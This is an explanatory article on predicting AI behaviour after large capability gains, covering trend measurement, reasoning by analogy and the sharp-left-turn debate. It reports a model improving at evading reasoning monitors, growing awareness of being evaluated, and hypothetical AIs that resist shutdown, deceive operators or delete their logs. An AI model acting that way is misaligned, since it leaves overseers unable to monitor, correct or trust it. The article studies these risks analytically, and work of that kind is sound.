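# Predicting how advanced AI will behave after large capability gains: analogies and their limits

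## What a capability jump is and why it makes behaviour hard to predict

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain abilities with each generation, and people who study the risks would like to know how a far more capable system will behave before anyone builds it. All their direct evidence comes from existing systems. Developers and outside evaluators have watched these systems write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks, and have some picture of when the systems follow instructions and when they don't. A much more capable successor might behave in the same way or quite differently.

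A capability jump is a gain in what a system can do that is large compared with the earlier rate of progress. When capability grows slowly, developers can test each version, fix the problems they find and expect the next version to resemble the last. A jump skips some of those intermediate versions, so people try to predict behaviour after the jump from evidence gathered before it. They often draw analogies with other things that became more capable, such as the human species, a person with artificially enhanced intelligence or a group that suddenly gained power. Others reason from the goals a system might have, extend trends from smaller models to larger ones, or poll experts.

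### Ability, inclination and unfamiliar situations

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A locksmith can open most of the doors on her street but leaves them shut. A test with a clear score measures capability, but propensity shows only when the system could have acted otherwise, so a weak system's propensities are hard to judge. If a model has never broken out of the computer it runs on, it may be unwilling or unable, and its record can't show which until it gains the ability to break out.

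The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the "orthogonality thesis", and by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allows some exceptions; for example, a very simple system could not hold very complex motives. The thesis is about which agents are logically possible and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build. If he is right, nobody can infer from a system's great intelligence alone that its goals will be sensible.

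Even a well-measured propensity may not carry over to new situations. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it later encounters. Suppose someone learns to drive over a dry summer, makes two hundred trips without an accident, and encounters her first icy road in January. Her record is good evidence about her driving on dry roads and about habits such as checking the mirrors, but it includes no trips on ice, where the hard braking that worked all summer makes the car slide.

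As AI systems become more capable, people tend to give them more work, which changes the situations the systems face. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures, the company's coding agents went from half an agent working day per researcher per day to 5.7, where an agent working day is eight hours of continuous operation. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI cautions that its success rates depend partly on which tasks staff chose to delegate as the models improved. Even a model whose dispositions had not changed would be meeting situations that earlier tests did not cover.

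### Counting a jump in years

"Large compared with the earlier rate" needs a unit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses years. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work), the size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. As a formula:

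size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

A hypothetical AI index rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If it gains 10 points in one month, it makes eight months of progress and ends that month about seven months ahead of its trend.

AI Impacts applied the method to the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. It counts 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them "large", meaning a century or more. Many of these are on irregular or poorly documented trends. Fourteen were both large and clear departures from a well-formed trend, and ten events produced all fourteen. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) explains that each of the ten events added more to some metric than another century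 on the old trend would have.

Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead. Neither of the two AI cases shows a jump of more than ten years. In ratings of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, the jump that AI Impacts picks out, in 2007, was worth a little over five years. The other case is the error rate in image recognition when the AlexNet system arrived in 2012, and that comparison rests on only two earlier years of data. The survey doesn't provide a base rate, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected of jumping. Their finding that 32% of trends had a large, clear discontinuity is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

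The size of a jump also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising. The choice of metric matters too. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not clearly increase explosive power per dollar.

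A lasting change in the rate of growth is a different case. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years, compared with every 104 years before. Such a change may not stand out in any single year, but after a few decades the total is far above any forecast based on the old trend.

### The pace in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI progress looks more like the printing press than the telegraph cable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines scores from many standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without that feature had been improving by 6 points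 a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The old trend of 6 points a year would not have reached that score until 2029, but the model arrived about when the newer trend implied. On either trend, the gain falls far short of the historical survey's ten-year threshold. Ten years of progress at the slower rate would be 60 points, and the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 is 36. A jump too small for a historian of technology to notice may still matter to AI developers, who release new models every few months.

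Extending Epoch's trend gives an index value of 168.0 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own versions of the index rise faster. OpenAI's has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. Anthropic's shows its models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate comes from an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

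METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). The same calculation on its previous set of tasks had given 109 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost three weeks.

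A larger problem was the shortage of very hard tasks. METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its 12-hour estimate came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A measure at its ceiling cannot distinguish a jump from steady progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models largely drafted under human direction, observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

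METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks. According to a second-hand summary of the main results, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

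Other evidence from real work supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons at 80% reliability on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart would imply. These findings don't refute the rapid trend on tasks that a computer can check, but they suggest that "capability" covers several quantities that change at different rates. A prediction about behaviour after a jump should therefore specify which abilities jumped.

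### How a jump can change what a system does

One way is that the system gains new options. Its goals are the same, but it can now pursue them by means it used to lack. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, behaviour and risks. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once a model can evade a monitor, its propensity to do so starts to matter, and the behaviour of less able versions is little guide to that propensity.

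A more capable system may also understand its own situation better. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, without a change of course, later models in the line will always be aware of evaluations. Two successive models seem to be weak evidence for "always", but the increase is a problem for anyone who relies on test results.

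The goals themselves may also change. Bostrom argues that a capable agent has a reason to resist this, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain, or one that changes its goals to suit what others want. An agent might also already want to become a different kind of agent, or it might drop a goal so rarely relevant that it isn't worth storing. He adds that people often let their own values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. These arguments concern an agent that alters itself, but developers who retrain a model can change its goals whether or not the model has any reason to want that.

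An observer may not be able to tell whether a new behaviour comes from a new ability, a new understanding of the situation or a new goal. For example, an assistant that has never deleted its activity logs might begin to do so after an upgrade. It may have just learned how to delete them, just learned that people read them, or acquired a new goal. A developer who misidentifies the cause will probably try to fix the wrong problem.

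### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

Bostrom thought prediction was still possible despite these difficulties. He described three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent (one far beyond human ability) would be motivated to do.

He calls the first "design competence". If we know who will build an agent and what goal they want it to have, we can predict before it exists that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. This works only if the designers can give the agent the goal they choose and that goal doesn't change as the agent becomes more capable.

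Prediction by inheritance uses a person's motives to predict the behaviour of a digital mind copied from that person's brain, since the copy might keep those motives even after enhancement. This method requires a direct human template, which is a much closer tie than training on human writing. It also requires the motives to survive both the copying and any later modifications, and Bostrom urges caution because either process could corrupt them.

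The remaining route, convergent instrumental reasons, requires the least knowledge of the particular agent. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any final goal, so we might predict that an agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. For this to work, the agent must pursue its goals with some consistency, those goals must be among the many that such aims serve, and the agent must be intelligent enough to see the connection. Bostrom expects this kind of prediction to become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which aims serve its goals.

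None of the three items on Bostrom's list draws on how earlier versions of the same system behaved. Little such evidence existed in 2012. Evaluators now have several years of records from successive models, but the list doesn't address how reliably they can use those records to predict the next model's behaviour.

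## How an argument by analogy works and how to test one

An analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines it as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) compares an electric circuit with a plumbing system. Water and electric charge have little in common, but pressure drives water through a pipe much as voltage drives current through a wire. The equations also have the same form, since pressure difference is flow rate times a constant and voltage difference is current times resistance.

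An argument by analogy uses such a comparison to reach a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion of an argument by analogy can be false even if both premises are true. Such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, as Kenny Easwaran notes in his review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, so people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough to make stronger arguments. The study of how AI will behave after a capability jump is one of these fields.

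### Similarities, and what connects them

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, once repeated a comparison she had heard on a podcast about art. It likens developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming while small, but it could tear off its owners' faces as an adult, however well they raise it. Matthew Barnett discusses the example in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024).

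Philosophers sort the contents of an analogy with terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is whatever holds in the source but may or may not hold in the target. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse arranged these in two columns. For the chimpanzee, they might look like this:

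| | Chimpanzee (source) | AI model (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | People shape its behaviour while it is weak | People shape its behaviour while it is weak |
| Positive | It is mostly gentle at that stage | It mostly follows instructions at that stage |
| Negative | Nobody bred its ancestors for gentleness | Developers select for helpful behaviour throughout training |
| Neutral | Adult drives emerge that its upbringing did not remove | Unknown |
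| Conclusion | It may attack its owners | It may harm its users |

In Hesse's terms, the similarities and differences across the table are "horizontal relations". "Vertical relations" run down a column and connect the facts within one case, for example by explaining why a gently raised chimpanzee attacks people.

Counting horizontal similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no agreed way to count properties, and people list the ones that suit their side instead of drawing them at random. John Stuart Mill relied on roughly this kind of count in 1843, when he argued that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they share any further property is 0.9, provided we know both of them well.

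An analogy between more similar things can even be weaker. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like present-day Mars than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life. An analogy can also work with very few similarities. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because he saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens on Earth when the rising sun lights a peak before the land around it. Light and shadow work the same way in both places, so he could also estimate the mountains' height.

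Hesse therefore required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected any analogy in which the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, and on her account that analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her causal requirement slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction.

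Bartha's own account sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. The source must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature we want to predict, and we must have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The connection doesn't have to be causal, and can be a mathematical proof, for example. A critical disanalogy is a difference between source and target that breaks the connection, and a single one can outweigh many similarities.

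Cotra's comparison leaves out why grown chimpanzees attack people. If they attack because of drives inherited from wild ancestors, the analogy applies to AI only if training leaves something comparable in place. If they attack because their owners rewarded gentle behaviour without changing what the animals wanted, the same could happen with an AI model, even though it has no wild ancestors. Both explanations fit the chimpanzees' behaviour, but they require different evidence about AI.

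### Explaining, showing a possibility and estimating a likelihood

When someone uses an analogy to explain an idea, the source can be fictional. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain how people might learn too late that they should have turned off a fast machine. The listener only has to know the story and see which part applies.

One chimpanzee that was treated kindly and still became dangerous is enough to refute the claim that kind treatment always produces a safe adult. Showing that an AI model could also turn dangerous requires Bartha's second condition as well, some reason to think that the connection could hold for AI. Philosophers often call the resulting conclusion "plausible", meaning that it deserves investigation, without assigning it a particular probability. For example, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new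 compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it was an effective painkiller.

The analogy gave Schaumann a reason to run the tests, and the tests provided most of the evidence. Someone predicting how an AI will behave after a capability jump can't run the decisive test, because the system doesn't exist yet, so it is tempting to treat the analogy as a substitute for that test.

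Estimating a likelihood is the most demanding use of an analogy. Besides knowing that the connection could hold in the target, we need some idea of how often it produces the predicted result and whether the cases we have looked at are typical. One example of a frightening chimpanzee can't establish either. Cotra says only what "could" happen, but a listener may still infer a probability.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is unusually explicit about what his comparison is for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that don't fit our concepts well. He can't give a direct example, since no human can describe an option that humans could never think of. So he imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and he writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

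In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this and would not understand it if someone told them. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. Elsewhere, a council debates whether ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light, and Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful.

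He calls the analogy "very much broken" in one respect, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He also sets aside how ants could have gained such influence and whether any of these forms of alignment is technically feasible. These gaps would invalidate a forecast of how AI will acquire its goals, but they do little to weaken his argument about what various kinds of success would look like if the difference in understanding were that large. He adds that the comparison is strained if the AI has no first-person experience, because the humans in his stories do.

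Conitzer hopes readers will finish more pessimistic about whether any sensible form of alignment is possible, though he admits his scenarios may not cover every approach. The stories give no reason to expect the gap between AI and people to be as wide as the one between people and ants. He discusses several smaller gaps, including one where the AI is vastly superior in only a few areas.

### Barnett's objection and the replies

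Barnett thinks that people who argue about AI risk rarely keep to such limits. He collected comparisons of AI to an alien species, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and a summoned demon, among others. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or show that something is logically possible, but he complains that people treat them as arguments for a particular view of AI without a credible model behind them.

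Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies selectively. He asks why they compare AI to a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would be an equally valid comparison. People raise both animals, but the dog suggests the opposite conclusion. Similarly, people who expect training to produce the wrong goals often cite human evolution, when they could cite the way a child learns. Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself. He thinks anyone who uses past cases to estimate a probability should search for all the relevant ones, including those that don't suit their view.

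Some commenters objected to Barnett's view, saying that nobody can reason about a technology that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something. Barnett had offered his own picture, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and fill roles shaped for humans. One commenter pointed out that this language brings to mind human children, and argued that an open analogy is better than a hidden one because readers can see what to attack. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument.

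Others said that critics should judge the point someone is making, not the source they use to make it. Future AI will be like aliens in some ways and unlike them in others, so whether the comparison misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. This seems right, and it fits Bartha's account, in which a difference matters only if it breaks the connection that the argument needs. But this standard requires speakers to specify their point, which those in several of Barnett's examples don't do.

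A more specific reply was that people have domesticated very few species, so a golden retriever is arguably a more cherry-picked example than a chimpanzee. Barnett responded that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas AI training does select for it. By this point the two sides were discussing a mechanism, selection for friendliness. If that is what makes dogs safe, we need to know how closely AI training resembles it and whether its effects would last through a large capability gain, which we can't learn from either animal.

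### What metaphors do in policy

Barnett worries that an analogy can plant a picture in people's minds even when the speaker doesn't intend it. Matthijs Maas reviewed related evidence from law and policy in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. In one 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. A majority of the virus group still favoured law and order, but a smaller majority than in the beast group.

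Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and grouped them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an optimisation process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen risks). He argues that these analogies influence which technologies people build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems and how courts apply the law. For instance, comparing AI to ordinary products makes product-safety law seem suitable, though it may miss risks that arise during development.

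Everyday wording can also imply a comparison. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) describes work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, who identified eight ways people describe AI as if it were human and gave advice on avoiding them.

Maas does not want people to stop using analogies. He holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true when choosing a regulatory approach, but a prediction about behaviour can turn out false. Some legal disputes also depend on facts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Opponents replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an inspector who measures every artwork. A judge choosing between the two analogies has to find out what the model contains.

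### "AI is different"

Sceptics about AI risk cite reassuring precedents, such as how slowly earlier technologies spread through the economy, and are told that AI is different. They object that this reply can be used to dismiss any precedent. A superintelligent system lies outside every sample of past cases, and nobody has described it precisely enough to rule out whatever difference people who give this reply rely on. They can also assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle. If they dismiss evidence from present systems too, no observation could change their minds.

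This objection is serious against someone who merely asserts that "AI is different", but weaker against someone who says which difference matters and why. There was never a clear way for electricity, television or telephones to automate all mental work. AI systems already do some of that work, so the earlier technologies are poor evidence about whether AI will do the rest. They may be better evidence about how long firms take to adopt a new tool, since firms still have to reorganise around it.

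AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies in this more specific way to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. It disputes six of their theses separately, including that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress. A reader can therefore accept some of its objections and reject others, which a bare claim that AI is different would not allow.

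Forecasters estimate how often something happens by counting outcomes in a reference class, which is a group of past cases. If advanced AI is literally unique, it is the only member of its reference class. That class then has no past outcomes to count, so it supports neither alarm nor reassurance.

A single past case helps only a little. Suppose we start out thinking that every possible frequency, from never to always, is equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability of the outcome in the next case:

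probability = (past occurrences + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated probability that an outcome will occur in the next case is 1/2 with no previous cases, and 2/3 after one case in which it occurred. Even that increase assumes that the new case belongs to the same class as the old one, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. Scientists can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment when they control the materials and know the background well. For example, one pure sample may be enough to establish a compound's melting point. No one has that control over the history of a species or a society.

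Wider classes, such as new technologies, new species or groups that gained power, have more members but suggest different answers, and each side can pick the class it likes. The same problem arose outside AI in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers disagreed about whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea, according to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors. More cases would not have settled that argument, because the advisers first had to decide which features of the earlier crises mattered.

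### Four questions to ask of an analogy

These problems suggest four questions for anyone who offers an analogy as evidence about AI after a capability jump:

1. What causal link does the source show between the shared features and the predicted behaviour?
2. Does the target share that link?
3. Does an equally good rival source point the other way?
4. How far should the analogy move our belief?

The last can be worked through with probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The rule for updating is:

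new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's good behaviour will break down after a large capability gain, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She then learns of an animal whose good behaviour broke down when it grew strong. If the model's behaviour will break down, she thinks there was a 90% chance of hearing about such a case. If it won't, she still puts the chance at 60%, because people who worry about AI look for such cases and usually find one. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so her odds rise to about 0.64 and her probability to 39%.

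Now suppose someone chose the animal before knowing how it would turn out, and its upbringing worked much like AI training. She might put the chance of such a result at only 18% if the hypothesis is false. The ratio is then 5, and her probability rises from 30% to 68%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the way someone found an example matters as much as how striking it is.

If a rival source, such as a golden retriever, favours the opposite conclusion by the same factor of 1.5, her estimate falls from 39% back to 30%. A second alarming animal with a ratio of 1.5 would instead raise it from 39% to 49%, but only if its evidence is independent of the chimpanzee's. A lion cub that turns dangerous for the same reason as the chimpanzee adds much less.

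The calculation also assumes that she has just learned about the source. Most analogies in the AI debate use facts that everyone already knew. If someone was thinking of dangerous pets when she settled on 30%, she has already counted them and shouldn't raise her estimate again because a speaker describes one vividly. Some philosophers conclude that analogies should be used to choose the starting probability, where they can show that a new hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

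New experiments on the source avoid this difficulty. Physicists can't visit a black hole, but they have built laboratory systems, called "dumb holes", that obey similar equations. Dardashti and colleagues argue that measurements on these systems could confirm predictions about real black holes. Crowther and colleagues object that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes. A similar objection applies to using experiments on today's AI models to predict the behavior of a far more capable one, since the researcher has to assume that whatever explains the result will still operate after the capability gain.

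## Human evolution as a precedent

People who expect a capability jump to change an AI's behaviour often cite the origin of human intelligence. The analogy has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives.
2. It produced brains with drives that served fitness under the conditions of the time, such as hunger, a taste for sugar and sexual desire. It did not produce a drive for fitness itself.
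3. Humans later became capable enough to satisfy those drives in new ways. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and artificial sweeteners taste like sugar without supplying its energy.
4. AI training also favours whatever scores well on some measure. It too may produce a mind that wants something else, and a capable enough mind will find ways to get it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made an early version of the point in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He asked why selection for fitness alone had produced brains that would invent condoms. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss a separate argument, about whether competition and natural selection among AI systems would make them selfish. The analogy with human evolution is about training, and it would apply even if only one AI existed.

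### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, uses the analogy to predict that some team will eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, far outside anything it encountered in training. He expects that it would probably need no special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks its alignment will fail to carry over when its capabilities extend to these new domains, and he calls this a "sharp left turn".

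He illustrates it with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that their operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and give correct answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. It has learned not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this carries over to new domains. But it no longer reliably accepts shutdown, and it begins to deceive its operators when deception is useful.

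Soares explains the difference by comparing capability to a well that systems slide into. Many different tasks reward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, which have a simple logical structure, like arithmetic. A system that improves enough will therefore end up with similar skills however it was trained. But those skills can serve almost any objective, and nothing comparable pulls the objective towards what the developers want. Staying in operation also helps with most objectives, as Bostrom argued, so a capable system has a reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

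This prediction combines two claims. The first is that AI capability will leap. In the usual account, human evolution involved two learning processes. Natural selection, the slow outer process, changed genes over generations. It produced a much faster inner process, the brain's learning within a lifetime. In AI, training would be the outer process, and some learner that forms inside the model would outpace it. Soares supports the claim by pointing out that people with machines far surpass other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He does not assume that the AI rewrites its own code, since humans gained these abilities without redesigning their brains.

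The second claim is that the system's goals will not stay in line with its developers' wishes as its capabilities grow. This can be true without the first claim, because goals could also diverge from developers' wishes during slow progress, though developers would then have more time to notice. The first claim can also be true without the second, because a system could gain capability suddenly and keep the goals it had.

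Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He expects models to do better on measures of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this is little reason to think enhanced chimpanzees would be more willing to remove their own hunger drive for the sake of fitness. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't specify the thresholds.

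Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the second claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not reassure people, he brought up the book's evolution analogy. He also said that an AI with no concern for people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for its own ends.

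In one of the book's examples, aliens study early humans. They might work out that humans will like fat, sugar and salt, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does. Similarly, people who know exactly how developers trained an AI may be unable to predict what it would pursue if it had far more options. This shows that the outcome is hard to predict, but concluding that it would be disastrous requires the further premise that most of the goals an AI might end up with would be bad for people.

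### Culture as the cause of the human leap

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is the best-known reply to the first claim. Pope agrees that human capability rose sharply, but he thinks the cause was a defect in evolution that AI training does not have.

In most animal species, each individual learns a great deal during its life and then dies, and nearly all of that learning dies with it. Only genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans found a way around this when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope makes a rough estimate of what that was worth:

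- A brain that updates itself twice a second performs about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
- Natural selection performs one update in the same time.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The estimate treats each brain update as worth at least one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is conservative, because brains probably learn more efficiently than selection does, but he has no direct measurement of the difference.

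On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when a huge amount of previously wasted learning began to accumulate. Developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of creating millions of small learners and deleting each one after a single outer optimization step. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last, so reusing all the earlier computation would not add much.

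Researchers have tried nested training, in which an outer process adjusts an inner learner. Pope cites one well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Pope concludes that an inner-to-outer ratio of billions to one would be absurdly inefficient.

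He argues that a developer could repeat the human leap for the same reasons only by creating an inner learner whose training objective did not include human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but this is not evidence about the safety of other manufacturers' cars.

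Pope does not rule out very fast progress, which could happen if AI systems take over AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. AI agents already do some AI research at OpenAI. Pope thinks both mechanisms would be less abrupt than the human leap and that developers can study them on existing systems. He considers seeking out new data riskier, because a model's values depend heavily on its data, and repeated rounds of training on its own output could change the model in unexpected ways.

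Pope also disputes the idea that modern people show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. A brain learns throughout life, so a person born today learns from the modern world, not from the Pleistocene. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of a similar design on different data, and Pope finds it unsurprising that they behave differently. Their situation differs from that of an AI model that keeps its learned settings while its circumstances change.

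### How much evidence one leap provides

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) thinks Pope demands too close a match between human evolution and AI development. In his view, it doesn't matter whether developers create an inner learner deliberately, the inner learner only needs to be better at the relevant tasks, not billions of times more powerful, and supervision helps only if it works. He also points out that reproductive fitness has always constrained culture, since groups such as celibate monastic orders limited their own size, but that this constraint weakened as culture began to change faster than human generations.

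He also thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble the human one. People learned to train other people and to prepare teaching material for their children, and AI systems that improve AI research or gather their own data would do something similar. If such systems matched human researchers and ran quickly in many copies, progress that once took decades might take years or less, which he considers sharp enough.

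His main objection is that the actual history must count as at least some evidence for worry about AI. If human abilities had instead grown gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would treat that as reassuring.

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope frames the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Soares's argument assumes that the human leap would have been very unlikely unless some general feature of learning systems causes such leaps. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain even without such a feature, because culture was bound to let people pass on learning that had previously been lost between generations. He considers Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, and says that observing it would contradict nearly all his models of how such processes gain abilities.

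The two positions are closer than they look. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is:

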